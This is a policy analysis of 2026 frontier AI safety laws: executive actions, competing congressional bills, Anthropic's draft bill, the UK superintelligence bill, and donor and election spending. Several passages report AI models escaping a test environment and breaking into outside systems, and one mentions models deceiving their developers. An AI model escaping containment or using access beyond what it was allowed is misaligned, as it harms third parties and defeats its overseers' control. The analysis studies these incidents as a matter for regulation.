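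A president can act much faster than a legislature. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the White House considered requiring a government review before companies released such models. The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 made the review voluntary. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

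Ten days later, the administration used its power over exports to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Mythos and the related Fable model. In practice, Bullock writes, this forced the company to withdraw Fable from the public. So the executive can already block a model without a new law, at least when an existing power fits. But Congress did not design export controls for this purpose, and Anthropic had no hearing beforehand.

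Outsiders also struggle to improve a policy they can't read. In August the White House described its voluntary review framework to a few companies but did not publish the details. More than two dozen safety advocates from the left and right asked for them, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued under freedom of information law (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

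On 29 September, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. The White House task force later gave developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to do so and to set up internal safety teams, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

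If the companies meet the deadline, the Accord will have produced outside auditors in about three months, while California has spent more than two years arguing about whether to require them. But the commitments are voluntary, and the auditors will have to start before the minimum standards exist, so the first audits may vary widely in quality.

The next president takes office in January 2029 and could undo most of this quickly.

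| Measure | What a new president could do | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order on voluntary review | Revoke it with another order | Test results and staff expertise |
| White House Accord | Abandon it or stop pressing companies to comply | Auditors that companies choose to keep |
| CAISI's testing agreements with five developers | Stop using them or seek to end them | Testing methods that CAISI has published |
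| December 2025 order against state AI laws | Revoke it and drop any lawsuits | The state laws, unless a court has struck them down |
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law | Challenge them in court or ask Congress to preempt them | The laws, unless that effort succeeds |

Joe Biden issued a broad executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. But the order had set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, and CSIS notes that most of the state bills adopted that threshold. An independent body that gets a definition into an executive order should therefore try to get it into a state law before the next election.

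### Technical standards

Drafters can also leave technical details to a standards organisation, which can change them without waiting for a legislature. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported SB 813 partly because technical requirements written into a statute might be obsolete before they took effect. But the California Chamber of Commerce points out that established standards organisations may consult thousands of experts over many years, which is a serious drawback when a new model appears every few months.

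Some laws already rely on outside standards. AB 1405 requires auditors to submit operating procedures that refer to applicable standards, including those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Similarly, the European Union's AI Act gives frontier developers broad duties, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can meet them.

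Courts can also make a standard matter in practice. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard may help the developer's defence, which gives companies a reason to get audited. SB 813 does not make a developer liable merely for failing to meet a standard.

Illinois probably offers independent bodies the clearest opportunity. Its law already requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards, so whoever writes the first widely used standard for AI audits will help decide what the law means in practice. A safety group could propose that auditors repeat a developer's most important tests instead of only checking its paperwork. The group would probably face competition from industry. According to LaCasse, OpenAI said in September that it was working with other frontier labs on "industry-led standards". Companies can also afford to send experts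 to years of meetings, which few charities can.

Government standards bodies are also exposed to politics. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Transformer noted that the announcement did not mention loss of control. A group worried about loss of control may therefore do better to take its proposal to an international or professional standards organisation as well.

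## What happened to draft AI safety laws after the incidents of 2026?

Green-Lowe wanted congressional staff to have a bill they trusted before a crisis came. His plan fits the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that politicians who suddenly want to act tend to pick up an existing proposal. In 2026 a series of AI incidents gave legislators a reason to act, and several legislators already had bills in draft.

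### The theory of policy windows

Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on about 250 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. Kingdon separates problems, proposals and politics, which develop more or less independently. Officials notice a problem, often because of a disaster or an alarming statistic. Specialists spend years revising proposals, whether or not anyone in power is interested. Politics changes with elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

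A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change makes leaders want to act. Advocates then have to connect their proposal to the problem and find politicians willing to back it. The window is usually short, because legislators may decide they have dealt with the problem, fail to agree, or move on. Writing a workable bill often takes longer, so Kingdon expects proposals already refined by specialists to do better than new ones.

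He also noticed that people who have spent years on a solution will attach it to almost any problem that gets attention, even when it fits poorly. A bill that is already drafted may therefore be wrong for the problem at hand.

The theory is hard to disprove, since anyone can say after a bill fails that the window was never open. It is more useful to ask which drafts advanced in 2026, whether work on them had begun before the incidents, and how far they got.

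### From Mythos to the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support an AI bill that would override state laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Lori Trahan agreed to support it and wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, had motivated her. In May, Anthropic demonstrated Mythos finding software flaws live to members of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

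Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. They argued in a joint article that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

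Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) collected objections to the draft. NetChoice, a technology industry group, feared that audits would expose trade secrets. Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned that the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. The leaders of two trade unions gave the draft a "hard no". Preemption caused the most trouble, and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called it a "non-starter".

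On 25 June the House Science Committee also advanced a smaller, separate Obernolte bill to put CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A week earlier Obernolte and three colleagues from both parties had written to the Commerce Department to ask what legal authority and technical evidence it had relied on for its sudden export controls on Anthropic's models (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026)). Even members who were not afraid of AI could want a clear statute to settle such questions.

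On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that some of its models had got into three organisations' systems. Mondaq (2026) attributes the Anthropic cases to a misunderstanding with the company's testing partner, not to a deliberate escape.

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and seven weeks after the June discussion draft, Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act. It kept the draft's rules for frontier developers but dropped the draft's sections on subjects such as the workforce and research. On the same day Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Homeland Security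 Department order them to do so. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

A summary of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) is dated 21 July, the day of the disclosure. The incident therefore drew attention to a text that already existed, as Kingdon would expect.

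One of the cosponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, then tried to amend the bill to address the incident. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August he asked for new language on containing models and for a committee markup in September. Congress had changed a drug bill in a similar way in 1938, when it added a safety test after the deaths from diethylene glycol. But LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was referred on the day it was introduced.

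### The September talks

In early September, a researcher resigning from Anthropic warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The warning "jolted" some members of Congress, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were already negotiating a bill, which Gold's sources called the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the text, which was not public.

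OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, used Kingdon's term when he wrote that "the AI policy window is open, for now". He urged Congress to prefer action to "policy perfection".

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what Reuters learned about a draft Senate AI bill. The bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have.

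On 16 September, twenty organisations and five individuals sent the Senate's leaders a letter (ARI, 2026) setting out minimum conditions for any such bill. The group was unusually broad. It included AI safety organisations such as Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies.

The signatories wanted the government, not AI companies, to set binding safety standards. They also wanted compulsory independent evaluations before a company deploys a model, even internally, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They described whistleblower protection and rules for children's chatbots as worthwhile but did not make them conditions. They did not endorse a particular bill, which probably made it easier for such different groups to agree. This also left them free to judge each new draft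 against the same conditions.

The senators did not get a bill through before the elections. Congress had little time left, and President Trump dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Cruz had also cancelled a markup before the August recess to concentrate on child safety.

So legislators had a problem and several proposals in September, but not enough political agreement to pass any of them.

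### The bills of November and December

The Democrats' victory on 3 November changed what sponsors could ask for, because a Democrat planning for January no longer needed a Republican co-author to get a bill onto the House agenda. A law would still need Republican votes in the Senate. Trahan published a summary of a stronger FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The same day, Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, followed by a discussion draft in early December. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

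Most of the comparison below comes from Hashim and colleagues. Lau and colleagues describe the revised FRONTIER Act's rules on AI research, and the terms of the July text come from PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking site.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
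| Who may block a model | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, by refusing approval | Commerce Secretary |
| Binding standards | None | Approval required before release | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Liability | July text protects auditors from most lawsuits | Not reported | Developers are liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
| AI-run AI research | Disclosure and audits | Not reported | CAISI may limit the growth of capabilities and require human oversight |
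| Start | July text allows 180 days to set up a reporting channel | Not reported | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to review a powerful model before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause AI development until the United States had safety rules.

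The sponsors disagree most about who should do the testing. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. His objection is strongest for weapons, where a proper test may involve secret information. But Public Citizen's complaint about missing staff applies even more strongly to a bill that puts government evaluators inside every leading company.

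The July breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so a rule requiring tests only before release would not have prevented it. The SAFE AI Act would require testing before a company uses a model internally, which covers more of the danger. But the breach happened during a test, so evaluators would also need rules for containing the models they test.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on AI systems that do AI research. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop them, and could also require people to stay meaningfully involved. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would only require companies to disclose such research and submit to audits of it. In Casper and colleagues' terms, the SAFE AI Act's approach is substantive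 regulation and the FRONTIER Act's is process regulation, so a sceptic of early legislation could reject the former and still accept the latter.

Trahan's revision was still only a summary on 26 November, a week after she announced it, and Obernolte had not joined it. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on which core ideas a final law should contain. No committee had voted on any of the three new versions by 5 December. The current Congress ends on 3 January, so these texts are mostly opening positions for negotiations in the next one.

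### The 18-month delay

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills but consider its start date its biggest problem. Most of its duties would begin eighteen months after it passed. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations when the law passed would need about a fifth of that by then. If it falls tenfold each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the model would need about 3%.

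If Congress passed the act in July 2027, most of it would start in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. A new Commerce Secretary would then have to run an untested system, and could easily delay it further if they disliked it.

The sponsors have a reason to allow some time before the duties begin, because officials have to write the standards, take public comments and hire evaluators who understand frontier models. If the duties began before the standards existed, companies would not know how to comply, and a court might side with them.

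The act's emergency power partly fills the gap, because the Commerce Secretary could order a halt almost immediately. But for the first 18 months the Secretary would have to recognise an emergency without most of the tests meant to reveal one.

A drafter could reduce the problem by having each duty take effect as soon as it is workable. Companies can report incidents before a testing standard exists. The July FRONTIER Act allowed 180 days to set up a confidential reporting channel, and the AI Kill Switch Act allows 90 days for its rules. Government access to models could also begin early, so that evaluators gain experience while their colleagues write the standards.

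### The British bill and the Commons report

Under ControlAI's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, as quoted by Mondaq, an AI system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security because it is able to displace, evade or disable the relevant human authorities. The bill would create criminal offences and, according to Pinsent Masons, require the government to seek a global ban.

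This definition would not age as a computing threshold does, because a dangerous system trained more efficiently would still be covered. But it gives developers no number to check, and a prosecutor would have to prove what a system could do to the authorities, ideally before the system did it. To address this, the bill would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to superintelligence. Someone would still have to decide which precursors count and in what quantity, so the regulations could easily reintroduce a computing threshold.

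The bill's second reading was due on Friday 13 November, but without government support it had little prospect of becoming law whatever happened that day. Ministers had also rejected amendments in the House of Lords that would have given them a "kill switch" for AI systems and data centres. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people developing or misusing systems elsewhere.

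Five days after the date for second reading, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of eleven MPs, published a broader case for legislation. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), notes that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation, so it may not see a model before release or hear about an incident.

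The committee lists ten gaps. Britain has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable. No law gives officials access to models, requires independent checks of safety claims or makes developers produce evidence of safety before release. Developers have no duty to report incidents, and the government lacks the power to restrict or halt a model. The committee wants stronger controls on training and internal use, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights. It also considers liability rules and whistleblower protection inadequate.

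Between them, the American bills address most of these gaps. The committee goes further by considering how different kinds of law would fit together. It suggests combining specific rules for known risks with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

Ministers do not have to follow a committee report, though by convention they reply within about two months. The report gives independent bodies a list of problems that MPs from three parties have already accepted, which may help them more than a bill the government opposes. The committee has also asked for evidence on a global convention, so groups can contribute to its next report.

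### Where the provisions came from

Independent bodies often say that a bill contains their ideas. The table compares some provisions of the 2026 bills with earlier texts. The Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025) describes the relevant parts of California's SB 1047, and Biometric Update describes the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

| Provision | Earlier text | Later text | Evidence of a link |
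|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | ControlAI's draft | UK bill | Strong, because Sobel introduced the group's text |
| Published safety framework | SB 53 | Great American AI Act, then the FRONTIER Act | Strong, because parts of the June draft repeat SB 53 almost word for word |
| Monitoring of AI self-improvement | July letter from AI company employees | Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Strong, because a sponsor's office names the letter |
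| Private bodies that check safety | Fathom's original version of SB 813 | FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | Moderate, because Fathom promoted the idea and praised the FRONTIER Act |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | New York's RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act | Moderate, because the June draft had used California's 15 days |
| Compulsory federal testing before release | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | SAFE AI Act | Weak, because the agencies and methods differ |
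| Ability to shut models down | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act | Weak, because only the idea is known to be the same |
| Developers' liability | SB 1047 | SAFE AI Act | Weak, for the same reason |

California's SB 53 is probably the best example of outside drafting reaching Congress. Independent groups sponsored the bill, and a draft in Congress borrowed from it about eight months after Newsom signed it. But the sponsors did not necessarily write every clause, and industry lobbying helped shape SB 53's final wording. The letter behind the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act came from employees of AI companies, not an independent body. More than 1,300 of them signed it, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

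Liability and shutdown powers had seemed finished after SB 1047 failed, but both returned in federal bills in 2026. This is consistent with Kingdon's view that specialists keep rejected ideas in circulation until conditions change.

Outsiders also seem to have influenced the changes between the June draft and the July bill. Rep. Lori Trahan's staff say in *What They're Saying* that seven weeks of feedback led the sponsors to narrow the preemption clause and improve the rules on auditing and reporting. Scott Peters, a cosponsor, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for compulsory audits, agreed that the bill reflected a lot of feedback.

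These statements support each other, but everyone involved benefits from them, since they make sponsors look open-minded and advocates look influential. None of the groups that Trahan's office quotes identifies a clause it wrote.

Comparing the texts gives firmer evidence of what changed. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the June draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, while the state laws had no such minimum for their basic duties. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk did not require the harm to come from a single incident, and its list of reportable incidents left out models that deceive their developers. The July bill followed the state laws on all three points. The comparison does not show who prompted the changes, since the drafters may have read the Forum's analysis, heard the same points from someone else or looked at the state laws again.

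It is just as hard to say what the September letter achieved. The revised FRONTIER Act lets states go further than the federal minimum, as the signatories asked, but still lacks binding federal standards. Judging by published accounts, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting all their conditions. But critics of the June draft had already objected to preemption, and Lieu was also demanding a federal minimum. The election then made that position easier to hold. Any of these could explain the change.

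Within a few months of each other, several people supported putting independent monitors inside AI companies, so nobody can attribute the idea to one author from the public record. In September, Schiff (2026) praised it in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. By early December, the SAFE AI Act's sponsors had proposed placing government evaluators in the companies, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

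The question is a little easier to answer for British committees, because they publish their witness lists and written evidence. Anyone can compare a group's submission with the committee's recommendations. Congressional offices rarely publish the private comments they receive on a draft.

### Did the ready proposals win?

Proposals that were ready got attention first, but none of the frontier safety bills had become law by early December. Kingdon's theory therefore explains which bills appeared in July better than it explains what happened to them afterwards.

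The FRONTIER Act, the bill that was most ready, also lost ground. In July Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". By October he thought that new bills should go further because political momentum had moved towards safety. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him making this point about a draft from Anthropic. Obernolte and Trahan had written the FRONTIER Act as a compromise for the politics of the spring, and after the incidents and the election many Democrats no longer saw a reason to accept its terms.

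An independent body could prepare for this by drafting a modest version of a bill and a stronger one together. If it has only the modest version when a crisis comes, others will write the stronger one. The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act both appeared more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, too late for September but perhaps in time for the new Congress.

Members of both parties had already introduced several bills to control exports of AI chips when the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive broke on 29 October. Within weeks they were circulating revised versions to attach to the yearly defence bill, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring also thought Congress might act on chips before January. These proposals had support from both parties and a larger bill to which they could be attached,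 which the safety bills lacked in September. But they mainly target sales to China, which many Republicans already wanted to restrict, so their progress does not show that attaching the FRONTIER Act to a larger bill would have been enough to pass it.

The new Congress may offer another chance to pass a safety law. Nat Purser of the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute told AP that she sees "real dealmaking potential", partly because state laws put pressure on Congress. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats look for overlap with the White House's legislative framework from March, which covers children's safety, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. The framework doesn't cover testing frontier models, so drafters would probably have to combine a safety measure with something the administration wants.

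### The risk of acting in haste

A legislature that acts straight after a shock may write a law for that event, or pass one that doesn't even cover it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the AI Kill Switch Act might not cover the July breach, the incident that brought the bill to public attention. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents are reportable only if they occur outside structured testing. The breach involved an unreleased model and began inside a test.

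Lieu and Moran may have drafted most of the bill before they heard about the breach. If so, the poor fit comes more from applying a ready-made solution to a new problem, as Kingdon describes, than from rushed writing. Either way, the remedy is to test a bill against the incident before voting on it. Independent bodies are well placed to do this because they can check the definitions line by line while members' staff handle other work.

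Legislators who revise a bill under pressure can also drop provisions by accident. The June draft included whistleblower protections that were missing from the July FRONTIER Act. The sponsors may have left them out deliberately, since Obernolte has a separate whistleblower bill in another committee. But a new reporting system works less well if employees can lose their jobs for using it.

So far, though, Congress has been more slow than hasty. Beyer is still asking experts for comments on the SAFE AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and their comments should catch some mistakes. Irreplaceable, a new campaign group, wants companies to halt frontier development so that Congress has time to write good laws. But a halt would first require either a law or the companies' agreement, and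 getting either could take as long as writing the safety rules.

Legislators can also act quickly on measures that would do little damage if they were wrong. The ROOT CAUSE Act, one of four cybersecurity bills that House Republicans introduced in November, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The bill has a Democratic cosponsor. The board could not punish anyone or write rules, but it could find out what went wrong and recommend changes. Its work would help Congress decide what the stronger bills should cover.

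## What makes a policy body independent?

Several 2026 AI bills borrowed ideas or text from outside Congress. Legislators who accept such help need to know whose interests the drafter serves. An organisation can be separate from AI companies and the government yet still depend on one of them for money, appointments, information or permission to publish.

Money is the most obvious weakness. A group with one large funder, or several who think alike, may have to close when its funders lose interest, as the Center for AI Policy did. Appointments matter because leaders may avoid offending whoever can dismiss them. Access to information is a particular problem in AI because only the developer can let an outsider test an unreleased model, and it may refuse access to someone who has published harsh findings. Freedom to publish means that no funder, client or minister can withhold or rewrite a report.

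Few organisations do well on all four. A professor with a permanent post can publish almost anything but may never see an unreleased model. A company's policy team knows its own models well but can rarely publish views its employer opposes.

### How capture happens

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture as an industry repeatedly steering regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To show that a rule that suits an industry is a result of capture, a critic therefore has to show that the industry brought the rule about and that the public lost by it. Among the state bills that CSIS compared, for example, the modest ones became law and the strictest failed. Lobbying could explain this, but so could cautious legislators.

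Officials can be captured without bribes or threats. In the same book, James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which officials come to share the views of people they meet often and admire. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and 15 of them mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss.

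Donors can have a similar effect on a research group. In 2017 the American think tank New America dismissed Barry Lynn's team, which studied monopolies, two months after Lynn praised a European fine against Google. Google and its chairman, Eric Schmidt, were major donors. New America's president denied that Google had anything to do with the decision and blamed Lynn's conduct. Outsiders could not tell whether Google had influenced the decision, so the think tank's reputation suffered either way.

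Governments can also pressure advisers, even those whose role is set out in law. In October 2009 the British Home Secretary dismissed David Nutt as chair of the official advisory council on drugs. Nutt had argued publicly that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than several illegal drugs. Several council members resigned in protest, and Nutt set up a rival committee with private money.

### A bill drafted by a regulated company

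On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill drafted by Anthropic, a company the bill would regulate. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft among legislators, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

The draft turns Anthropic's June policy proposal, *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), into bill text. The framework covered developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents.

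Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1bn in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode points out that the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model in use.

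The table compares the draft with the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1bn in damage | At least 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1bn in damage |
| Who checks the developer | Evaluators that register with the government and certify themselves | Auditors that the government licenses |
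| Stopping a model | A judge must agree first | The Commerce Secretary can suspend it, and the developer can then go to court |
| Updating the rules | Mostly by a new act of Congress | Officials write and revise regulations |

The two thresholds are almost the same, and Anthropic took its figures from California law. Anthropic would gain more from the other three differences. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Without licences, those evaluators would have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Illinois.

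According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would also override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child safety or civil rights laws. States could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that the bill would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to block a dangerous model. Anthropic had argued in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that preemption should be "surgical", and its framework would have left states their full powers unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, thinks the draft fails that test.

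If the draft had been law in July, OpenAI would have had to report that its models had escaped their test environment. The Commerce Department could have stopped those models only by convincing a judge that they posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1bn in damage, though the breach had caused no harm on that scale.

Parts of the draft are better than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim praises its provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. Bullock adds that it gives auditors a continuing role and better access to information. He at first called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had offered. He also suggested that the blocking power might be weak for a respectable reason, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse a stronger one. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since CNA reported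 that the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

Industry's allies also attacked the draft. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objected that its definition of a frontier model could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to a Russian-language report, *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026).

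Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied within two days of the leak, in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the harm thresholds, and said the company was looking for ways to stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators. He wanted the standard for blocking to be high enough to prevent abuse but not so high that the government could never use the power. He also wrote that the bill would not replace export controls, but this is hard to reconcile with CNA's account, in which the text bars every other federal agency from suspending a model.

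Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI accidents may be irreversible. He also rejects the comparison with workplace safety law that Cimino used to defend the role of the courts.

Bullock liked Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November, which called for a much stronger law, but he had lost patience with Anthropic. According to Common Dreams, he wrote that the October draft was the only federal bill the company had promoted and that it contained none of the essay's ideas. He predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong bills and invited it to prove him wrong by backing one.

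OpenAI's policy framework from June has a similar imbalance. Khan's markup for the Institute for Security and Technology finds that the framework specifies preemption far more fully than the methods for measuring risk or the bodies that would assess it. Two documents are a small sample, but they suggest how legislators could use company drafts. Companies know a great deal about containing a model or giving an auditor useful access, so their clauses on those subjects may be worth copying, but someone else should write the clauses on who can stop the company.

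### Donors and congressional fellows

Safety groups depend on a small number of rich donors, some of whom have a stake in AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of the money for Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic.

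In October 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, ran the programme. Some fellows worked for legislators who were preparing AI bills. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention away from present harms, such as discrimination, and towards the catastrophic risks that interested the funder. They also feared that remedies for those risks, such as licensing, would protect the leading developers from competition.

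Horizon replied that it did not tell fellows what to advocate, and Open Philanthropy said it had no part in choosing or placing them. Other outside funders have paid for congressional fellows for decades. That December, Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

A fellow works for a member who can ignore the advice, so a fellowship gives a donor less control than hiring a lobbyist would. But in Zelizer's experiment with state legislators, briefings from inside the legislature increased support for bills, so fellows may well have influence. Nobody seems to have compared the bills of offices that had AI fellows with those of similar offices that did not. Donors can also have an effect without giving instructions, because they choose which kinds of expertise to pay for.

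### Spending on the 2026 elections

AI donors also tried to influence who sits in Congress, mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates. The totals in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and most of the donor details come from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

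| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Total spending | At least $54m | More than $63m, by its own count |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | About $8m against him | About $15m for him |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
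| Candidates elected | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |

Together the networks spent at least $117m. Stan gives a lower figure of $79m from a tracker that covers only House and Senate races. Leading the Future's spending of more than $2m on Byron Donalds, who won the election for governor of Florida, explains a little of the gap.

The success rates don't show which side had more influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Even a winning candidate may not do what a donor wants. Donalds supported state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders opposed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a planned second gift of $25m after the company's employees protested.

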